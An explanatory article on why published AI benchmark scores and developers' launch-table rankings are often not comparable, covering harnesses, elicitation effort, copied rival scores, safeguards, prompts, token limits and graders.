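# Ranking AI models by published benchmark scores: comparability, reliability and elicitation effort

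## What a benchmark score measures, and what a ranking assumes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers, companies and governments use benchmarks to measure AI models much as schools use standardized tests, a comparison made in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The practice is older than language models. In the late 1980s DARPA, the US defence research agency, needed a way to judge whether the artificial intelligence projects it funded were making progress. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the agency chose concrete problems, gave entrants public data for building their systems, and scored everyone on data they had not seen. Public leaderboards, which list entrants in order of score, grew from that arrangement.

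Developers usually release a language model with a table comparing its benchmark scores with those of rival models, and readers use the table to rank the models. How informative that ranking is depends on how each score was produced.

### A science question, from prompt to score

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), Diamond keeps the questions from a parent set of 448 that two independent experts both answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. On the parent set, experts scored 65% and non-experts scored 34%, although the non-experts had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour on average. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about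 25%. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out.

One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let an observer tell them apart. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, an open-source version of the test, puts an instruction above the question telling the model to reply with "ANSWER" and a single letter. The grader, a short piece of code, looks for the letter and compares it with the answer key. The score is the share of questions with the right letter, and each question is worth about half a percentage point.

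Even for this simple test, the evaluator must choose which version of the model to run, since developers update models under the same family name. The evaluator also chooses the wording of the instruction, a limit on the length of the reply, and settings such as temperature (how much randomness enters the choice of each word) and, on newer models, reasoning effort (how long the model thinks before it answers). Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared four common implementations of GPQA Diamond and found four different wordings of the instruction, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.

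A score also depends on how the grader treats badly formatted answers. Some older models scored well below the guessing rate in Epoch AI's own runs. Yi-34B-Chat, for instance, averaged 15% over 16 runs because many of its replies did not follow the required format and earned nothing. Its score therefore reflects both its scientific knowledge and how well it followed the format.

The best models have since come close to a perfect score on the test. Another independent tester, Artificial Analysis, ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3% in its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. A third, Vals AI, has stopped running the test on new models and labels its *GPQA Diamond* "archived". Its stated reason is that scores have saturated, meaning they are too close to the maximum to separate one model from the next.

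### A software repair, from issue to score

Agent benchmarks are more complicated. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to what they return. For the best-known programming example, *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub and kept 2,294. Each of these had resolved a reported problem (an "issue") and came with at least one automated test that failed before the change and passed after it. The strongest model they tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* later announced a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators had checked. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these with the best open-source software then available for running it.

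Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how an evaluator runs a single task. The evaluator starts a container, a sealed-off virtual computer, and copies in the project as it was when somebody reported the issue. The container has no network connection, and the evaluator deletes the later project history because it contains the human programmer's fix. The prompt describes the issue, the project, the available tools and the token budget (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). It also tells the model not to change the tests.

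A model can only produce text, so it needs other software, called a harness, to act for it. The harness consists of the prompts, tools, memory, retries and control loop around the model during a test. When the model writes a request to run a command, the harness runs it, returns the output with a reminder of the remaining budget, and waits for the next request. Epoch AI's harness is a simple loop with a command line and two file-editing tools. Its budget is two million tokens, with a separate, larger allowance for text the system has already processed and stored. The loop ends when the model submits its work or exceeds the budget.

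The grader then runs the tests that the original fix had turned from failing to passing, along with others (a median of 51 in the original benchmark) that check whether the rest of the project still works. The task counts as solved only if all of them pass, with no partial credit.

### The score belongs to the tested system

A model's benchmark score can change when part of the test setup changes, such as the harness, environments or token limits, even if the model stays the same. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded all three for SWE-bench Verified and re-ran the key models. Their scores rose significantly, although the models themselves had not changed.

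A score therefore measures the tested system, which is the exact combination of model version, settings, harness, tools and safeguards that produced it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report all of these, together with the budget. The shorthand "Model A scores 60%" leaves out most of these details.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested three models of similar strength in three harnesses on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 led in the barest harness with 55.0%, Kimi K2.6 in the middle one with 59.0%, and GLM-5.1 in the most elaborate with 65.5%. The changes of leader may well be luck, since Kimi K2.6 led by half a point, or one extra solved task in 200 attempts. The effect of the harness itself is less likely to be luck, because all three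 models gained between 8.5 and 13 points from the barest harness to the most elaborate.

### Who publishes scores

Developers publish scores they measured themselves, and the maintainers of a benchmark often run an official leaderboard. Independent testers such as Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI run benchmarks under their own settings and sometimes get different scores. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured a mean of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the difference to evaluation settings but could not trace it further, because those who report scores often leave out the prompt and temperature.

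Second measurements of this sort are rare. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, and 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported, the developer's entry gave less detail. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

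### From a higher score to a more capable model

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow from educational testing the idea that validity is a property of an inference drawn from a score. They write the general pattern as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, support an inference I. More ambitious inferences need more assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka also borrow a comparison between such an argument and a bridge, which can collapse if one span fails, even when the others are sound.

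For launch tables, the inference starts from the fact that A's published score is higher than B's. Getting from there to a claim about the models takes six premises:

1. Each score belongs to the model whose name stands beside it.
2. Both scores come from the same test under equivalent conditions.
3. Both models received comparable elicitation effort.
4. The gap is larger than chance would readily produce.
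5. The questions are sound, neither model has seen them, and both developers prepared equally for questions of that kind.
6. The chosen benchmarks, and the weights they carry, represent the ability that the ranking is about.

Therefore, A is more capable than B in that ability.

The first premise is not trivial, because one model name can refer to several systems. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra once for each reasoning setting, with 96.3% at "Xhigh" and 96.1% at "Max", so anyone who gives GPT-6 Astra a single row in a table has to choose which score to report. Readers can seldom check whether conditions were equivalent, because many published results omit the settings.

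The same two entries differ by 0.2 points, less than half of one question, so ranking them also requires assuming that the gap is not due to chance. Larger leads can be doubtful too. In a December 2025 run by Inspect Evals, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7% on GPQA Diamond and GPT-5.1 scored 65.2%, with standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in a score) of 3.2 and 3.4 points. If the two errors are independent, two models with the same underlying accuracy would differ by at least that much about one time in six.

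The fifth premise is known to be false for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original human fix or verbatim details of the problem statement for some tasks. The evaluators took this as a sign that the models' training data had included those tasks, which is one form of contamination.

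The last premise often goes unstated. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with general capability. A lead on GPQA Diamond is a lead at answering hard multiple-choice science questions. Calling it a lead in science or intelligence requires a further argument about what such questions represent.

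Elicitation is the work of drawing out the best performance a model can give on a task. Elicitation effort is the time and money an evaluator spends on that work for one model, including trying different setups. It is easy to confuse with equivalent conditions.

A benchmark comparison can rank two models in the wrong order even under identical conditions, if those conditions were tuned for one of them. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether A or B is better at repairing software, and writes 2,000 new tasks with sound tests. Neither developer has trained specially for them. The evaluator spends three weeks adjusting the instructions and the format for edits until A performs as well as it can, then runs both models with the same setup, tools, token budget and grader. A solves 70% and B solves 64%. The standard error of each score is about one point, so chance alone is unlikely to explain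 the six-point gap. But if the evaluator had spent another three weeks adjusting the instructions and format for B, it would have solved 74% and ranked first. B's elicitation gap (the distance between its measured score and what better elicitation would have reached) was ten points, while A's was close to zero.

### Scores, order and usefulness

The weakest conclusion a table of benchmark scores can support is that one tested system outscored another on a particular test. This conclusion requires only that the scores be reported accurately, and it leaves open whether the difference came from the model, the harness or luck.

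A ranking of models is a stronger claim and needs the six premises. But it can be right even when the scores are wrong, as long as they are all wrong in the same way. A broken task that no model can pass, for example, lowers every score without changing the order. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a well-known case from image recognition. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet benchmark with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse than on the original, but their ranking held. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) finds something similar across eight agent benchmarks. Under several kinds of change, including a change of harness, predictions of the agents' order kept a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with the real order (1 would be a perfect match), while predictions of their scores became much worse.

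*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports less reassuring results on how far different harnesses agree on the order of the same models. With 1 again meaning full agreement, its estimates range from 0.85 on one benchmark to 0.15 on another, though the lower estimate has a wide margin of error. These findings are compatible because a rank correlation over a long list of strong and weak systems can stay high even when closely ranked models switch places. Readers of a launch table usually care about the order of those closely ranked models. In a 2017 contest to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, which Freiesleben and Zezulka also discuss, redrawing the test data at random changed the winner for predicting school grades more than half the time.

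The strongest claim, that one model is more useful than another, does not follow from the six premises. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, showed 296 AI-written code changes to four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that maintainers also reject some human-written changes. On average, their acceptance rate was about 24 points below the automated score. METR does not conclude that benchmarks are useless for comparing models, and it notes that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. But the shortfall varied between models, and GPT-5's changes were markedly weaker in code quality than those of the Anthropic models in the sample, a difference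 that the automated tests do not measure.

Buyers also rarely deploy the same system that an evaluator tested. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that a benchmark study and a workplace study may both be sound and both use the word "model", yet examine different systems. The benchmark study might test a bare language model, for example, while the workplace study tests a product with document search and a human reviewer. In that case, the benchmark result does not support the workplace result. As an example of a claim that went beyond its evidence, Reynolds cites vendors of legal research tools who advertised their products as free of hallucination because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

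## How developers put their comparison tables together

Developers usually run only their own models for a launch table and take most of the other scores from rivals' announcements or public leaderboards, even though the table looks like the record of a single experiment. The first week of September 2026 is a useful example because four developers released models that week and all published a score on the same coding benchmark. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 followed a day later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra before the week ended.

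### Four scores on DeepSWE

The shared benchmark was DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks that the company Datacurve wrote for 91 open-source projects. On Datacurve's public leaderboard, as Epoch AI describes it, an agent works on each task without internet access, and a program hand-written for that task tests what the finished code does. Every model uses the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, and attempts the full set four times. The score is pass@1, which here means the share of all attempts that succeed.

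Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, collected the four launch figures.

| Model | Score at launch | Where the score came from |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | Meta's own run at "max" reasoning effort |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | OpenAI's launch page; Datacurve's leaderboard later had the same figure |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | Google's launch table; the leaderboard later had 73.8% |
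| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | Anthropic's own run, averaged over five trials |

As Marie points out, nobody measured the four models in one controlled experiment, so the table does not reliably show that Meta is first and Anthropic well behind. The developers' own pages support her point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied Fable 5.1, gives the number of trials but not the harness. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* attributes its 75.4% to the "max" setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 74.1%, with a general note that scores are the highest at any effort setting. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, which tracks published results on the benchmark, lists the same figure for Astra from Datacurve's leaderboard on September 22, so OpenAI may have published Datacurve's measurement instead of its own. The top three scores are within 1.7 points of each other, or about two tasks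 out of 113, so their order may also be due to chance.

Meta compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Claude Opus 5 at 74.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0%, and according to Marie it took both scores from Datacurve's leaderboard. OpenAI lists 73.7% and 72.7% for the same models. Datacurve's web page shows whole percentages, as LLM Reference notes, so Meta probably copied the rounded numbers and added a zero. The rounding slightly favored Meta's rivals, cutting Muse Spark's lead over Opus 5 from 1.7 points to 1.4.

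OpenAI's DeepSWE row draws on at least two sources. Its 73.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash matches the leaderboard and differs from Google's own 73.7%. Its 67.4% for Fable 5.1 matches Anthropic's system card, so the lowest score in the row came from a different evaluator than the others, and possibly a different harness. This may have lowered Fable 5.1's score. LLM Reference lists a 68.8% that Anthropic measured in July 2026, but doesn't name the model. If the model was Opus 5, Anthropic's setup scored it about five points lower than Datacurve's did, and Fable 5.1 might have scored close to the other three models on the leaderboard.

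Marie found a clearer sign of copying in another row of OpenAI's table, for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that agents carry out on a command line. At launch, the row repeated a block of four numbers from Anthropic's table: 55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3. The last number is the score of OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic had taken it from the benchmark's public leaderboard. OpenAI later changed the row. Vellum, a company that sells an AI assistant, recorded 42.0% for Claude Fable 5 in its account of the launch, but OpenAI's page has since shown 44.5%, the public leaderboard's figure. Astra's score changed from 57.7% to 57.9%.

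Developers kept mixing setups through the autumn. Later in September, according to LLM Reference, Alibaba's Qwen team reported testing Qwen3.8-Flash on DeepSWE in two harnesses and published the higher score. In October, Moonshot published a score for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Claude Code harness. By then, the highest published score was the 79.0% Meta reported for Muse Wonder Full.

### One model, several scores

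Conflicting scores are easiest to see for a model that several developers include in their tables as a competitor. In early September that model was Claude Opus 5, whose scores on two benchmarks differed between developers' tables.

| Score of Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 75.4% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench | 26.9% | – | 26.9% | 50.3% |

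Some of the disagreement on OSWorld 2.0 arises because developers reported results on different sets of tasks. The benchmark consists of 108 long tasks in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic ran the August 2026 edition with later corrections, including fixes to task setup and grading that it had reported to the benchmark's creators. It warned that its results were not directly comparable with those on earlier editions, but Marie found in Google's methodology notes that Google had copied Anthropic's 75.4%. OpenAI rejected the modified version in a footnote and used a subset of tasks that works offline, on which the benchmark's creators had run the Claude models themselves.

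The choice of which Opus 5 score to compare against affects the order. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the offline subset, ahead of Opus 5's 70.2% on that subset but behind the 75.4% in Anthropic's table. OpenAI's decision to use the offline score favoured its own model, but it is defensible because only that comparison uses the same tasks for both models. The choice of metric can also change the order within one table. In Meta's table, Opus 5 leads Muse Spark 1.3 by 68.3% to 66.9% on partial credit, but Muse Spark leads by 32.0% to 31.4% when a task counts only if the agent completes all of it.

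The gap between Opus 5's scores in the two tables is much larger on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores also differ widely, at 19.6% in Anthropic's table and 46.7% in Meta's. Marie thinks that gaps this large point to differences in the benchmark's version, the harness, the tools, the budget or the scoring, or some combination. Opus 5 is ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in both tables.

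Combining scores from different developers' tables can produce a misleading ranking. The raw scores put Muse Spark 1.3 (49.6% in Meta's table) above GPT-6 Astra (41.4% in OpenAI's), but comparing each model with Opus 5, which appears in both tables, reverses the order. Muse Spark scored slightly below Opus 5 in Meta's table, and Astra scored more than 14 points above it in OpenAI's. This comparison is better evidence than the raw scores, but it is not conclusive, because a change of setup can help one model more than another.

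### The rules for rivals' scores

Some developers publish rules for choosing which scores to report. In its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for the first Muse Spark in April 2026, Meta states that it reports either a rival's self-reported score or the score from Meta's own run of the model, whichever is more favourable to the rival. It uses the highest reasoning effort for its own model and for the others. On coding and agent benchmarks, Meta instead quotes the self-reported score whenever there is one. Where it does run rivals as agents, it warns that its tools and prompts may not suit them, so the results may fall short of their best performance.

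According to Marie, Meta chose among its own runs, official leaderboards and rivals' disclosures for the Muse Spark 1.3 comparison table. Tenten's developer site reports that Meta took the highest comparable figure.

Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), published in February for the Gemini 3 Deep Think model, uses developers' self-reported scores for all non-Gemini models unless it notes an exception. Google prefers results at maximum reasoning effort and otherwise takes the best available. It ran rival models itself on several tests for which it found no published score, including the 2025 mathematics and physics olympiads. Some of these runs failed because Claude Opus 4.6 returned empty answers on the mathematics and chemistry olympiads and connections to GPT-5.2 kept timing out on programming contests. Google omitted those results instead of counting them as zeros, which avoided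 giving the models meaningless scores but left them out of the comparison on those tests. Anthropic similarly takes rivals' scores from other developers' publications or public leaderboards in general, and runs rival models itself only in some cases.

There is a good case for quoting a developer's published score for its own model instead of re-running the test. The developer knows the model's quirks and has an incentive to find the setup that suits it, whereas a competitor may never discover that the model needs a different tool format. On a test of locating buttons in screenshots, Meta suspected that Grok 4.2 was using a different coordinate system from the one in the test, and it dropped the result because it could not be sure that the score reflected what Grok could do. Marie also considers quoting better than an unfamiliar or badly tuned re-run, provided that the source is clear and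 the protocol is the same.

A lot can depend on whether a developer quotes a competitor's scores or runs the competitor's models itself, as HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, shows. OpenAI ran the Claude models on it instead of quoting Anthropic's scores.

| Model | Anthropic's score | OpenAI's re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.3% | 60.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.1% | 58.1% |
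| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 56.4% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% in OpenAI's run. It leads Fable 5 by 2.5 points if Fable 5's score comes from OpenAI's re-run, and by 0.1 points if it comes from Anthropic. Every Claude model scored between 2.4 and 4 points lower in the re-run than in Anthropic's figures, though their order stayed the same. One reason to prefer the re-run is that OpenAI used the same grader and the same adjustment for answer length for all the models. However, OpenAI was also selling the winning model, which could be a reason to doubt its results.

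Meta's rule of taking the better score slightly inflates its rivals' results on average. Suppose two measurements of a model have the same true mean and independent, normally distributed errors, each with standard error σ. The larger of the two will then exceed the true mean by σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ. With a standard error of 2 points, the rule adds about 1.1 points to each rival's score on average. This makes any lead Meta's model still has slightly more convincing.

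When a developer quotes a rival's published score, the two models' results may have had different amounts of work put into them. Marie describes the typical case as a new model with a fresh run, the newest harness and the highest effort setting, next to rivals represented by older, rounded or lower-effort results. One example in OpenAI's table is FrontierCode, a Cognition benchmark that fails any code change that touches files outside the task, even if the extra change is useful. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 lost points this way at high effort, and that an instruction to be brief reduced the problem. It published the score without the instruction to avoid altering the official test. OpenAI ran Astra with an added message telling it to avoid "unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity". Its table lists Astra's 64.5% on the larger version of the test beside Anthropic's published 63.6% for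 Fable 5.1.

OpenAI says that it did not optimize the message for the benchmark and that Astra receives something similar in Codex, its coding product. This is a fair defence if readers want to know how Astra will perform in Codex. But the lead is only 0.9 points, and Fable 5.1 did not get the same help in the run that produced its score.

Quoted scores can also become outdated. Anthropic's September figures for OSWorld 2.0 replaced those it had published for Opus 5 earlier in the summer because the task files had changed, so a rival that had correctly copied the earlier score would have had an obsolete one within weeks. Scores also become less comparable when only one developer repairs a benchmark. When Meta tested the first Muse Spark on SWE-bench Verified, it corrected the tests for five of the 500 tasks, three of which no correct solution could have passed. The corrections added up to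 one point to Muse Spark's score, and a rival's self-reported score would include that benefit only if the rival had made the same corrections.

### When the name stands for a different system

All of this assumes the first of the six premises, that each score belongs to the model listed with it. The best-known counterexample involves OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard original mathematics problems. In December 2024, months before o3 was available, OpenAI announced that the model had scored over 25%, when no other model had passed 2%. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

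Epoch AI suggested that the scores might differ because OpenAI had used a stronger internal harness or more computing power, or because the two tests had used different sets of problems, 180 in one and 290 in the other. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that the released model was different from the o3 it had tested in December on its own benchmark. The December figure may well have been accurate for the system that OpenAI ran, but it was a poor guide to the o3 that customers received four months later, and readers of the announcement had no way to tell.

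Muse Spark 1.3 is a milder case, since Meta labelled the setting. The model scored 75.4% on DeepSWE at "max" reasoning effort, which Meta withheld for further safety tests when it released the model. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026) points out that developers could build only on lower settings such as "xhigh". Meta's table shows a rise from 55.0% for Muse Spark 1.2 to 75.4% for version 1.3, but the older model ran at "xhigh" and the newer one at "max", so an unknown part of the 20-point improvement comes from the extra thinking. Meta had reason to be careful because it had previously published benchmark results from a version of a model that most users could not get, as Fortune (2026) recalled when the first Muse Spark came out.

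Anthropic created a different ambiguity in June 2026 by launching one model under two names, which shared a column in its launch table. Claude Fable 5 is for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has different safeguards, is for a small group of approved organizations. When Fable's safeguards flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in less than 5% of sessions and said that Fable otherwise performs effectively the same as Mythos.

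Putting Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in one column caused little error on many benchmarks. R&D World (2026) used Anthropic's system card to separate the scores and found 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 80.0% for Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder credited Fable 5 with the 80.3%, an error of 0.3 points. The difference was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex harness, so it trailed the publicly available Fable 5 by 0.9 points and the restricted Mythos 5 by 4.6.

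The same problem recurred with version 5.1 in a table published by a competitor, OpenAI. The table lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI says in a footnote that the score comes from Mythos. The public Fable 5.1 does not allow users to develop such attacks, according to Zeeb (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained*. Similarly, OpenAI tested its own model, Astra, without the production safeguards and got 42.4%, although the released version refuses to write exploits.

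This comparison is reasonable for a government that wants to know how dangerous the underlying models could be, but it is nearly useless to a customer choosing between the two products. Leaving the safeguards on creates the opposite problem. Anthropic scored Fable 5.1 as zero on any OSWorld task in which the safeguards intervened, which represents the product fairly but probably understates the model's capabilities.

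### Which benchmarks get into the table

A table of accurate and comparable scores can still mislead if the developer chooses which tests to include. Suppose two equally capable models take 20 tests and each leads on ten of them. Either developer could publish only the ten tests on which its own model leads, and that model would appear better on every test in the table.

Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.1 had seven rows, and Zeeb notes that the model beat Opus 5 on every one. The summary table in Anthropic's system card is longer, and Opus 5 leads in three of its rows: two variants of SWE-bench and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. Neither table includes DeepSWE. Fable 5.1's score on that benchmark, 67.4%, appears only in a separate passage of the system card, along with Anthropic's complaint that the benchmark's tests reject some valid solutions. Anthropic disclosed all of these results, but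 most people who read a launch announcement never open the system card, which is more than 200 pages long.

Other tables from that week include results where the developer's own model trailed a competitor's, so they do not fit a simple story of cherry-picking. Meta's table shows Muse Spark 1.3 behind Opus 5 on five of the six agent benchmarks, and behind on partial credit in the sixth. OpenAI included Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 and Fable 5.1 scored 65.7, and Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test on which Astra was almost eight points behind Fable 5.1.

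In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined which benchmarks 11 developers featured in their release announcements throughout 2025. They picked the developers by their standing in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and in Stanford University's AI Index. Seven of the developers were American or European and four were Chinese. The researchers went through the announcements of 139 releases by hand and recorded every benchmark mentioned. They left out system cards and technical papers because they wanted to study what companies advertise to the public. Of these releases, 112 featured at least one benchmark, and together they featured 231 different ones.

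Most of these 231 benchmarks cannot support a comparison between companies, because 146 of them (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release. To rank the benchmarks by popularity, Baack and colleagues multiplied the number of developers using a benchmark by the number of releases featuring it, then took the square root. This prevents a company with many releases from deciding the ranking alone. A benchmark that one developer features in 40 releases scores about 6.3, while one that eight developers feature in ten releases in total scores about 8.9. The mathematics test AIME 2025 came first, followed by GPQA Diamond and the programming test LiveCodeBench. Even AIME 2025 appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the tenth most frequent benchmark appeared in 24.5%.

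Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standardized measurements. Their figures are better evidence of fragmented benchmark use than of developers' motives. The sample mixes language models with image, audio and video generators, which need different tests, and more than a quarter of the benchmarks were new in 2025, so rivals had had little time to adopt them. Readers also cannot tell from an announcement which tests a developer ran and then left out, which they would need to know to measure cherry-picking directly.

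The evidence that developers label benchmarks inconsistently is harder to explain innocently. LiveCodeBench's creators present it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it did the same. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes used it as evidence of reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". So two tables can list the same test under different headings, or use the same heading for different tests.

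Baack and colleagues found that 43.9% of the authors behind the 231 benchmarks worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. OpenAI featured ten benchmarks that it had created. Its launch page for GPT-6 Astra also included internal tests of design, data science and database migration, which outsiders cannot run.

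## Prompts, graders, hardware and hosting

Two developers can run the same benchmark under different conditions. Each chooses the wording of the prompt, the limit on reply length, the grader, the computers that agents work on, and the servers used to access the model. In experiments that changed one of these choices at a time, the effect on the score ranged from undetectable to 93 points.

### Prompts and sampling settings

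GPQA Diamond leaves an evaluator little to decide, yet the four implementations that Epoch AI compared all differ.

| Implementation | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Form of the answer | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Yes | Not specified | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Yes | "Answer" and a letter on the last line | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | No | The letter of the option | 1 |
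| Groq's openbench | No | "Answer" and a letter on the last line | 0.5 |

Even a single benchmark implementation may prompt models differently. OpenAI's simple-evals uses a long system prompt for two older Claude models, a one-line system prompt for several GPT models, and none for reasoning models.

To see how much this matters, Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of about 12 questions. Repeated runs of one implementation varied by a similar amount, so the differences were not statistically significant. The test has too few questions to rule out a real effect of two or three points, but Epoch AI thinks the prompt typically matters little for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks.

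Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found a similar result for sampling settings. They varied the temperature and a related setting, top-p, for four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two multiple-choice benchmarks. None of the eight comparisons showed a significant change in accuracy. The models already did well on these tests, which left less room for a setting to affect their scores.

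Small models are more sensitive. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tested 15 open models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. They combined four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options, and ran each of the 16 configurations with zero and with two solved examples in the prompt. Every model answered the same questions under the same configurations. Across four benchmarks, this gave 270 pairs of models to compare.

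In 221 of the pairs, the same model was significantly ahead with and without examples. Another 33 pairs showed no significant difference in at least one of the two settings. In the remaining 16, the lead reversed, and 15 of those involved a single model, Llama-3.2-3B. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples and trailed it by 16.6 points with two examples. The cause was mostly formatting. When Li and Ni presented the same two examples as earlier turns of a conversation, instead of pasting them above the question, Llama's accuracy rose from 67% to 89%.

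Leads that appeared both with and without examples usually survived new wordings. When Li and Ni tried four more wordings on ARC-Easy, only one of 93 such leads reversed. But this result assumes that all models get the same prompts. To test what happens when they do not, Li and Ni compared each model with itself, using half of the configurations for one score and the other half for the second. Averaging the results with and without examples produced a false winner in 18.7% of cases, and requiring a lead in both settings cut this to 3.6%. A launch table that mixes scores from several developers carries the same kind of risk, though probably a smaller one, because its models are much larger than those Li and Ni tested.

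The order of the solved examples can also affect scores. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad academic test, ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% across five orderings of the same five examples. With only one model and five orderings, this is weak evidence of the typical effect.

### Output limits

The 93-point effect comes from a limit on reply length. Verma ran the same copy of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and changed only the maximum number of tokens allowed in each reply. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, because almost every reply stopped before reaching an answer, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

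Most of the rise came between limits of 128 and 512 tokens, as the model's score went from 4.85% to 92.04% and the share of cut-off replies fell from 99.1% to 3.0%. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 changed seven final answers and corrected none.

An 8-token limit is absurd for mathematics, but a milder version of the fault is easy to miss, and the same limit can be generous for one model and too short for another. When Verma turned on the model's thinking mode with a limit of 256 tokens, it spent the whole allowance on reasoning and scored 8.4%. Without thinking, it had scored 51.55% at that limit. Verma recommends publishing the share of replies that reached the limit beside every score. If that share is high, the score partly measures the limit. (Whether a model that can already finish its answer does better with a larger token budget is a separate question, which comes up later.)

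### Graders

Exact matching, which the GPQA Diamond grader uses, marks a right answer wrong when the model gives it in another form. Verma graded a single set of GSM8K replies by three plausible rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after a required marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "the answer is", gave 54.59% because it sometimes picked out an intermediate result.

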